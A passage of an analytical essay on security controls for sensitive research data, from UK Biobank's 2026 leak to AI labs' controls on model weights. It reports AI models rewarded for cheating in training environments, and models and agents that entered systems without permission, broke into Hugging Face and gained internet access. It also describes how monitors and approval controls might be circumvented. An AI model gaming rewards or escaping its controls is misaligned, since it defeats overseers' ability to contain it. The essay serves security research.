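The last step is an egress control, a limit or check on what leaves a system, and it requires the most judgement. A table may reveal a patient's diagnosis if one of its cells describes only one person. Arenas and colleagues don't believe anyone can properly audit a spreadsheet, so they want reviewers to see the script and know how the researcher calculated each number. They found published guidelines for checking tables and simple statistical models, but none for more complex machine-learning methods.

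A model trained on medical records is also an output, and it may retain parts of the records. Arenas and colleagues recommend that experts review such a model before release. In 2026, UK Biobank's oversight committee warned that someone might prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data.

### Planning for people who mean well

Arenas and colleagues planned for accidents, deliberate attacks and what they call a "workaround breach", in which well-intentioned researchers get around a control to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to a personal device. They think this is more likely when people are tired of controls that are unnecessarily strict or don't work. An environment that is stricter than the data require can therefore cause a leak, by giving researchers more reason to take the data out.

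Their remedy combines training with obstacles that a skilled person could overcome, but not by accident. They concede that the design cannot fully prevent a researcher from running a program that captures her screen. If the screen shows 50 people's records at a time, a program taking one image a second could copy half a million records in 10,000 images, which would take under three hours. A researcher might copy a file to her laptop without much thought, but nobody would capture records this way absent-mindedly.

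They also ruled out secrecy about the system as a form of protection. Research institutes have to publish their work and keep the public's trust, so an attacker can easily learn what data they hold and how they protect it.

Arenas and colleagues accept that academics have a lot of autonomy and never follow institutional policies perfectly. Even if an institute requires researchers to use its secure environment, some may analyse sensitive data elsewhere. The designers consider themselves "morally responsible" for any resulting breaches, even when the researcher has broken a rule. They therefore treat ease of use as part of security, because the environment can't protect data that researchers analyse outside it.

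This reasoning is consistent with other research centres' experience of shared accounts and unpopular login prompts, but Arenas and colleagues offer no measurements to support it. They tried the design mainly at the institute's Data Study Groups, where researchers work together on other organisations' data. They do not report a survey of the participants, the number of workarounds or how long researchers waited for their results to be reviewed.

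### Five tiers of sensitivity

The design has five tiers, so that researchers face strict controls only when the data needs them. Many projects use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and anyone with the key can reverse the replacement. The right tier for such data depends on how confident the people classifying it are that nobody else could identify the individuals.

| Tier | Typical material | How researchers connect | Software available inside | Copy and paste out |
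|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public data, or data that could be published without harm | Any device, over the internet | Anything on the internet | Allowed |
| 2 | Pseudonymised data, with strong confidence that it protects identities | Own laptop, through the institution's network | Full public libraries, up to six weeks old | Forbidden by policy |
| 3 | Personal data, or pseudonymised data with weak confidence | Managed computer in a research office with restricted entry | Approved packages only | Blocked |
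| 4 | Data whose release could endanger people, or that a foreign state might try to steal | Managed computer in a locked room without phones | Approved packages only | Blocked |

The imagined astronomer's unpublished images would belong in tier 1, where she could log in over SSH and install what she liked. From tier 2 upwards, researchers can use only a remote desktop, because SSH includes convenient commands for copying files. Arenas and colleagues thought a rule against using these commands would not be enough, so the system has to block them.

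Arenas and colleagues consider the step from tier 2 to tier 3 the most important for both researchers' productivity and the institution's risk. At tier 2, the epidemiologist can work at home on her own laptop. At tier 3, she must work in an office, on a computer she doesn't administer. They describe control over researchers' computers as one of the most controversial subjects in the field. They recommend letting scientists compile and run their own programs on managed computers, so that people can also use these computers for ordinary research.

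The tier depends on what researchers do with the data as well as on the data itself. Anyone can read public social media posts, but a list of people whose posts suggest an undiagnosed neurological condition is much more sensitive. If the epidemiologist decides halfway through to add data on air pollution, she and the hospital have to classify the project again. Reclassifying is a sensible precaution, but it could burden exploratory research, where plans change often.

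The independent referee is there because the data's owner and the researchers have opposite biases. The owner loses little if a tier is too strict and can blame the researchers for any delay, while the researchers lose little if it is too lenient because they bear less of the risk of a leak. Arenas and colleagues want other researchers to referee without pay, as they do for journals, and admit that this may be hard to establish.

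### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank provides the best evidence of how scientists and operators behave when a popular dataset moves into a restricted environment. Approved researchers had been downloading its data to their own computers since 2012, according to its oversight committee's June report (UK Biobank, 2026). They signed an agreement to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when their project ended, normally after three years.

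The genome sequences of half a million people take up petabytes (thousands of terabytes), too much to send to every research group. Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, gave £20 million for a cloud platform, which opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. They could analyse the sequences only on the platform but could still download most other data.

UK Biobank ended most downloads in mid-2024, telling researchers that the data was growing and that it wanted more secure control. It marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed their results for publication. A researcher could modify a table of participants' records, save it as a result and download it. UK Biobank told researchers not to do this in its training and rules, but the platform did not check.

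UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics that calls for safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (Progress Educational Trust, 2026) reports that the British government also built its new guidance on genomic data around these principles. But UK Biobank had interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, which happened after the files had left the platform. In March 2026, a month before the leak from the platform became known, the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking".

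UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check outputs. It estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and decided to develop an automated system instead. Eighty people each working 220 seven-hour days a year could spend a little over four hours a year on each of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list. That much checking is not excessive for such sensitive data, but it would have been a large expense for a charity.

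The operator, not the scientists, had therefore decided not to use the strictest control. Researchers who used the platform before April 2026 had accepted remote analysis, but most had never had to wait for somebody to approve their results.

### Accidental leaks and data for sale

When researchers were allowed to keep copies of UK Biobank's data, some accidentally made it public. Journals often require scientists to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data to GitHub along with it. A newspaper investigation found dozens of such cases, including one file with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people (*De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, Digital Health). UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to have data removed, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026), an editorial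 in the medical journal BMJ.

None of the files contained names or addresses. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will in 14 years. Rocher and Morley reply that UK Biobank has played down the danger and that people in such data can often be identified. Both could be right. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to identify participants, or someone has succeeded without telling anyone.

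In the Turing design, the tier would depend on how this disagreement was resolved. The data would go in tier 2, where researchers can use their own laptops, if the people classifying it were strongly confident that nobody could identify the participants. If their confidence were weak, it would go in tier 3, which requires managed computers in restricted offices. UK Biobank would struggle to impose those requirements on researchers in 60 countries.

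UK Biobank now requires researchers to run a checking tool before they post code on GitHub, and those who break the rules risk a permanent ban (*Use of third-party code-sharing repositories*). The platform reduces accidental publication of data more reliably, because researchers who work there have no copy to post.

The leak that closed the platform was deliberate. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings, most of which offered help with analysis or results that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and at least one of these datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to the *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026).

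In two of the three cases, project leaders told UK Biobank that somebody outside the project had exported the data through a registered researcher's account. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other was a temporary employee at a different hospital. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the leaders said. The origin of the data in the third case remains unclear. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from the listings.

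Arenas and colleagues had well-meaning researchers in mind, not people who put medical records up for sale. But a workaround may have helped the sellers, if the registered researchers had lent out their logins to save a colleague the trouble of applying for access. Someone may also have taken the logins without permission. It is unclear from the project leaders' published accounts which happened.

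UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the anonymous warning. Its own internet searches had not found the listings, and its platform provider flagged unusual downloads only after they had happened. An outsider was also the first to discover the theft in Singer's case in San Diego.

UK Biobank is too confident when it says that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once it checks all outputs. A check should catch a plain table of participants' records, but it wouldn't stop someone from capturing the screen, and a skilled researcher might hide records in a file that looks like an ordinary result.

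The platform also can't take back copies researchers already have. More than 4,000 projects received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting data they no longer had a right to keep.

Arenas and colleagues feared that researchers could lose the public's consent to use personal data after a breach. The immediate loss at UK Biobank was small. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The effect on recruitment for future studies could be larger, but it will take longer to appear.

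### Months without access

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, ending any analyses that were running. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026) later promised in *UKB-RAP* a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. On 14 September, researchers were still asking when they could get back in.

The platform later passed an independent security review but still needed approval from the government bodies that supply health records, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. On 13 November, almost seven months after the closure, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) said the phased reopening was still to come. By comparison, the 2020 attack on the ARCHER supercomputer kept scientists out for ten days.

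Few people complained formally at first. By 7 May, UK Biobank had received 97 support requests about the incident, about one for every 295 researchers on its mailing list, compared with 1,182 about ordinary matters in the same period. Researchers worried about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and platform time they had already paid for. The staff who read these messages thought most people understood the need for the closure but were losing patience because they didn't have an end date.

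These figures probably understate the frustration, because they cover only the first two weeks and some researchers complained privately to senior staff. They also measure reactions to losing access altogether rather than to a restriction on downloads.

Researchers will return to a stricter UK Biobank system. SC Media reports that the new controls include compulsory two-factor authentication, automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity and limits on data transfers. UK Biobank will also restrict uploads from untrusted sources, according to its page *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, and Caixin reports that it plans to vet researchers and institutions more closely.

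UK Biobank's *Will the UKB-RAP be different?* tells researchers to expect few changes to how they analyse data, but they will not be able to download any results at first. Staff will then check a limited number of outputs by hand, and UK Biobank hopes to have an automated system by early 2027. UK Biobank's June report scheduled that system's decision-making software for April to June 2027, so the manual stage may last longer than researchers expect.

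In the first phase, UK Biobank's rules will be stricter in one respect than the Turing design's rules for its most sensitive data. At the Turing Institute, even a tier 4 project can release results after a review. A scientist who returns to UK Biobank in this phase will be able to produce a chart but not put it in a paper. The length of the queue for manual checks could strongly affect whether she stays within the rules.

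### Convenience, or no other route to the data?

Researchers may use a secure environment because it is convenient, or because they can't get the data any other way. UK Biobank has argued that its platform is convenient. According to DNAnexus' launch announcement, *Innovative cloud based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility*, researchers who downloaded data needed a lot of storage, computing power and technical skill. DNAnexus, the company behind the platform, had a reason to emphasise this, but the argument is convincing for genome sequences, which few groups could store themselves.

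It is less convincing for questionnaires and hospital diagnoses, which fit on an ordinary computer. From September 2021 to mid-2024, researchers could either download such data or analyse it on the platform. At the end of that period, about 3,000 current projects held downloaded copies. UK Biobank describes the people who joined the platform after downloads ended as "predominantly new users". Many researchers seem to have kept downloading for as long as they could, and moved because they had to.

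That doesn't prove they disliked the platform. A team with a working system has little reason to rebuild it elsewhere, and some teams probably used both. The platform also charged for computing and was less developed in its early years. UK Biobank has not published how many projects chose the platform for data they could have downloaded.

Some researchers objected to the change in 2024. International groups that study medical images complained that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created a process for exemptions. About 200 institutions had exemptions in 2026, most of them valid until the end of that year. The recorded objection was to missing tools, not to giving up copies of the data, so better software might have satisfied many of these groups.

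UK Biobank's effort to have old data deleted shows how much influence it has when it controls access. Hundreds of institutions ignored its reminders while they had little to lose. UK Biobank then made deletion a condition of returning to the platform, and SC Media reports that most researchers complied. A few remained barred because they had not removed data from private code repositories. Georgia Tech's professor had also complied when the university stopped billing for his contract.

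In September, a researcher asked on UK Biobank's forum whether people who couldn't download results could "at least continue analyzing data". The researcher preferred an extremely restrictive system to none at all. This is a single comment, but one would expect it from someone who depends on this dataset.

On this evidence, researchers moved to the platform in 2024 mostly because they had no other route to the data, while convenience explains much of the use of genome sequences. Needing the data makes people log in, but it doesn't stop them from lending a password or exporting a forbidden file, and it may make this more tempting if the approved process is slow. A secure environment therefore probably has to be convenient even when researchers have no alternative.

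UK Biobank could test this with records it already has. It could measure the share of new projects between 2021 and 2024 that used the platform for data they could also have downloaded, adjusting for the cost of computing. A high share would support the convenience explanation. It could also compare applications before and after downloads ended. A sharp fall among scientists who could use a different dataset would suggest that the others stayed only because they had no alternative.

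As UK Biobank introduces output checks, it could also publish how long researchers wait for approval and how many files it rejects, and look for shared logins and disguised exports. If longer waits led to more evasion while the number of users stayed the same, this would show that researchers need the data but don't accept the checks.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require the security standard NIST SP 800-171 for certain controlled human genetic data. Researchers may keep the data on their own institution's computers if those computers meet the standard. An institution can upgrade its own system or send its researchers to an outside one that already complies. The best evidence that convenience draws scientists to secure research environments would come from those whose institutions have upgraded, because any of them who still chose such an environment would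 be giving up a copy they were allowed to keep.

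## What does this predict for research staff at AI laboratories?

Scientists who want UK Biobank's records have to accept its platform because they can't get the records anywhere else. Researchers at an AI company are in a similar position, since only their employer can give them its newest model and the computers to train the next one. The academic evidence suggests that they will tolerate controls that don't interfere with their experiments, but will find ways around any that stop the experiments from working.

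Any prediction about AI laboratory staff based on these academic studies is a hypothesis to test. Nearly all the scientists studied had to use the controls, and few investigators checked whether they worked around them. Many of the scientists worked on data that would become public, so their dislike of limits on copying is a poor guide to how people treat a company's most valuable secret. AI companies have published a good deal about their controls but almost nothing about how their staff respond to them.

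### Where the two workplaces are alike

Researchers at AI companies constantly write new programs and run them on large shared clusters. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI attributes its "unique security challenge" to how varied this work is and how fast it changes. Allowing only approved programs on the cluster would obstruct these researchers as much as it would the imagined astronomer.

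Working fast also causes similar problems. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Each task, with the program that scores it, is called an environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reports that by spring 2026 its staff were building environments faster than it could check them, and that "messy code accumulating over time" had caused other faults. Trusted CI's interviewers found the same pattern in scientific software that had grown from one person's script. Anthropic has far more money than those projects, so money alone doesn't prevent these problems.

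Some AI researchers also publish with people at other institutions, as academics do. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a 2025 paper whose co-authors included leaders from four competing companies, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

An AI researcher has no grants to take elsewhere, as a university scientist may have, but she has similar bargaining power because a competitor may want her skills. Bonifield (2025), summarising a report in Wired, writes that at least two employees had left OpenAI over restrictions on research. The restrictions concerned what OpenAI would publish about the economic harms of AI, and most of Wired's sources were anonymous, so this is only weak evidence of how staff would react to security controls. But it suggests that some researchers will leave over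 limits on their work. A researcher who leaves also takes her knowledge of the company's methods, which a limit on copying files can't prevent.

### Where they differ

The most important difference between AI laboratories and academic computing is secrecy. The astronomer intends to publish her images, but an AI researcher's employer loses a great deal if someone copies its model weights, and so does the researcher if she owns shares in the company. She may also believe that a stolen model could help people build weapons. She therefore has reasons the astronomer lacked to support a control on copying. Her employer can't adopt Berkeley Lab's strategy of accepting brief intrusions, because an intruder needs to take the weights only once.

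An AI company employs its researchers and owns their work computers. Control over researchers' machines is controversial in universities, but a company can issue managed laptops. It can require the same login everywhere without negotiating with dozens of universities, and it can dismiss people who break the rules. Its chief executive can overrule both the research team and the security team.

Outsiders have begun to work inside these companies too. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in some categories, such as model designs, that it considered especially likely to leak. Like guests at a supercomputing centre, these visitors have another employer and may need to publish their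 findings.

AI companies can also afford security specialists. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. A company with that many security staff should be less constrained by the lack of time or money that held back many academic projects, although its researchers may still be short of time when facing a deadline.

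These differences make compliance much easier to enforce, but they don't guarantee acceptance. A researcher who would have ignored a rule at a university may follow it at a company because she fears losing her job, or she may evade it more carefully.

### How laboratories control access to weights

Researchers were studying how to protect weights before most of these controls existed. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND and the company Pattern Labs, published an interim report in 2023 and the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024.

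OpenAI described its own controls that June. Staff request access to sensitive systems through AccessManager, a service the company built. More than one person has to approve a request for storage that contains model weights, and the permission lapses after a set period unless the researcher renews it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest suitable permission, so that staff would not ask for broad ones out of convenience.

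Anthropic introduced a similar control in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections. An employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps.

1. She proves her identity with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
4. Her permission ends automatically after a limited period.

An intruder who steals one employee's login therefore still needs somebody else's approval. This protection depends on how carefully the second person reads the request. The imagined astronomer approved her collaborator's phone prompts whenever he logged in, and two colleagues who trust each other could approve each other's requests just as routinely.

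The two companies' accounts cover several of the same controls.

| Control | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | More than one approver; permission expires | Security key, stated reason and second approver; permission expires |
| Outgoing traffic | Only to listed internet addresses | Limits on how fast data can leave |
| Software | Extra isolation for some higher-risk tasks | Only approved programs on company devices |
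| Code changes | More than one approver for infrastructure changes | Extra reviews for some changes |
| Exceptions | Allowed, with other measures to compensate | Plans to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" |

Anthropic wrote that its rules for reviewing code did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no measurements.

The limit on how fast data can leave is the most distinctive of these controls. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 protections* that the limit is useful because the weights are so large. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Neither company publishes its limit, so the last column of the table below assumes 10 megabits per second for the whole research environment.

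| What leaves | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's charts and logs (50 megabytes) | Under 0.1 seconds | 40 seconds |
| The same from 500 researchers (25 gigabytes) | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| The weights (2 terabytes) | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |

A limit like this gives security staff more than two weeks to notice a theft, and delays each researcher by less than a minute a day if the others are not sending files at the same time. The delay could become a nuisance if they all send results before the same deadline. A thief could also shrink the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, and then copy them in under five days.

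In its 2025 standard, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats these controls were meant to stop. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The researcher in the four steps above fits this definition, though approval by a second person may still hinder her.

Anthropic has since tightened its controls. By August 2026 it had reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as revised on 19 October 2026, sets a January 2027 target for "eyes on everything", which means central records of all its critical development work and AI systems that search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. This monitoring resembles Berkeley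 Lab's network monitoring but goes much further, and employees know about it.

### When security stopped research in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

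Anthropic also banned changes to its main RL environments for about a month that April, mainly because some of them rewarded models for cheating. Over 10 per cent had problems. The company paused its riskier environments again for several weeks in the summer, after it found that Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Some of these environments were still paused at the end of August.

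OpenAI's interruption was more sudden. In July, hundreds of its AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

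OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not paused development over safety concerns before. The company said its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of projects using Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

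OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments. According to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a research model exploited a configuration mistake on 2 September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October and barred internet access while training its most advanced models.

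These cases are good evidence that an AI company will interrupt valuable research for security, at least when its own models have attacked somebody. It is unclear whether researchers agreed with the decision. Neither company reported complaints, resignations or workarounds, but both wrote their own accounts and had reason to appear careful. Managers closed the systems and let staff return only on the new terms, much as at ARCHER and KIT after the attacks of 2020.

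OpenAI's recovery also resembled KIT's in that both organisations had to adapt a blunt restriction before research could return to normal. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code on the research clusters, then opened a more limited and secure way for them to do so, and finally reviewed the remaining projects one by one.

### What staff have said in public

Public accounts from staff at these companies are mainly about secrecy. None appears to describe waiting for a second approver or losing internet access during an experiment.

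The most detailed account concerns Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers at OpenAI. In September 2026, while investigating a leak about its models' design, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company dismissed them a week later. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

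According to Hindustan Times, Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI objected to their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak had used both Signal and OpenAI's internal chat system to talk to an outside researcher who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. He called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". If his account is accurate, he and OpenAI disagreed about which practice was secure, much as some scientific software developers distrusted password managers.

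Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the executive's email almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is right, she wanted a stricter control on her access than OpenAI had set.

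### Limits on copying weights will meet fewer objections than limits on experiments

This prediction rests mainly on KIT, where a ban on SSH keys broke automated research, and on UK Biobank, where the recorded objections to ending downloads were about missing tools. An AI researcher can train, test and modify a model without taking its weights out of the cluster. But if she loses internet access, her program may fail because it can't download software it needs.

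A researcher may still need to move model weights regularly if her company trains models in several data centres or sends them to outside testers. A limit on copying would then limit her experiments. The prediction could also fail if staff value secrecy enough to accept both kinds of control without complaint.

A company could test this prediction by counting requests for exceptions to each control, per hundred people affected. OpenAI, for example, could compare requests under its ban on internet access during training with requests under its older rules on access to weights. The prediction is wrong if people ask for exceptions to the weight rules as often as to the ban.

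Anthropic may already have useful data, because it runs ordinary work in prototypes of highly secure research environments to measure the loss of productivity. In May 2026, it doubted that completely isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built the prototypes and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon, but it had not published the measurements. A breakdown by restriction would help, because an average for the whole environment could hide a single control that caused most of the loss.

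### Repeated approvals and broken automation will lead to workarounds

MFA stopped unattended programs at supercomputing centres. A program that tests a new model every night will have the same problem if a person has to approve each request for the weights. This is probably the most reliable of the predictions, because it depends more on how the controls work than on anyone's attitude.

A researcher in a hurry could request access for the longest period allowed, or ask a friend who approves every request. She might also copy the weights to a less protected part of the cluster, where her program can read them. The limit on outgoing traffic would not detect this, because the file never leaves the cluster.

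Researchers could also work around controls by giving an AI agent broad permissions so that it doesn't stop to ask for approval. In August, Anthropic was building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could do so at the time.

AI companies have more ways than universities to keep researchers from bypassing the approved route for access. They can write their own approval software and give each program narrow permissions. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and a model could also check simple access requests. If the approved route is fast and available at night, researchers have little reason to avoid it.

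Access records could help test this prediction. If 200 researchers each need one approval per working day, their colleagues handle 44,000 requests over a 220-day working year. A very low rejection rate could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable, or that nobody was reading them. To find out, security staff could add some requests with obviously inadequate reasons and count how many are approved. They should also look for unauthorised copies of weights inside the cluster. If the company then gave some teams faster approvals, workarounds should decline in those teams. If they did not, that would count against the prediction.

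### Senior researchers will get more exceptions

This prediction is based on the Georgia Tech case, where the professor allegedly got an exemption from antivirus software because of his contracts. A leading AI researcher may be just as hard to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged exceptions to their controls, but neither has said who gets them.

The 2026 pauses are some evidence against this prediction. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, which must have had powerful supporters inside the company, and Anthropic held whole teams to its criteria. But OpenAI later restarted that run while still holding back some smaller experiments. It may have had good reasons to review the most important run first, but someone whose small experiment was still waiting could have concluded that important projects got priority.

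AI companies also have more reason than Georgia Tech did to refuse a senior employee who asks for weaker security controls. The risk at Georgia Tech fell on the Department of Defense, but a company that weakens the protection of its own model weights bears much of the risk itself. However, a manager responsible for releasing a model on time may care more about the deadline than about an unlikely theft.

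A company could use its list of security exceptions to test whether staff who are more senior or control more computing get exceptions more often and for longer. Senior staff may need more exceptions because they work on more sensitive systems, so the test should compare people who gave similar reasons. The prediction is wrong if senior and junior staff with similar reasons get exceptions equally often and for equally long. An outside auditor would be better placed to run the test than a security officer whose budget depends on the people on the list.

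### Reviewers will dismiss warnings that hold up research

One scientific software project went without security warnings because there were too many of them. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged faulty RL environments but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers dismissed the warnings. They may have been overloaded or under pressure to keep training going, or the warnings may have looked wrong.

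OpenAI's newer rule for its most serious alerts could prevent this. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An overloaded reviewer therefore can't keep an experiment running by ignoring the alert. But a reviewer who doesn't want to stop a colleague's experiment has a reason to call the alert a false alarm before being sure.

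Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated that its system needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors, although this varies a great deal. If monitoring comes out of a research team's fixed computing allowance, only about 83 per cent is left for experiments. Researchers could then have a reason to ask for less monitoring even if it never interrupts them.

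To test the prediction, a company could put harmless but clearly faulty environments into its review queue at random times. If deadline pressure causes the mistakes, reviewers should approve a larger share of these environments when a training run is waiting than at quiet times. If the share is the same, better warnings or training would probably help more than protecting reviewers from deadlines.

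### Fear of dismissal will reduce evasion, and honest reporting too

A respondent to the 2020 survey didn't want funders to learn of security weaknesses. An employee who could lose her job has an even stronger reason to hide a mistake, but she also has a stronger reason not to evade controls. Staff may therefore evade controls less often but hide more of their mistakes.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. He was describing other people's fears after losing his own job, and OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for speaking out. Still, employees may become more cautious if they can't tell which conversations break the rules. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors.

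The prediction could fail at a company that monitors its systems closely enough to find problems without anyone reporting them. But Anthropic's planned records of its development work wouldn't include conversations on personal phones, so an employee who wants to avoid the records could talk there instead. If she has seen colleagues report mistakes without being punished, she could also believe that reporting her own promptly will protect her.

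A company could compare the number of security mistakes that employees report with the number that its monitoring finds independently. If dismissals make employees less honest about mistakes, the self-reported share should fall after a widely publicised dismissal. The company could also promise some departments in writing that it won't punish people who promptly report accidental mistakes, and extend the promise to other departments later. If reports didn't rise in the first departments, fear of punishment would probably not be why employees fail to report mistakes.
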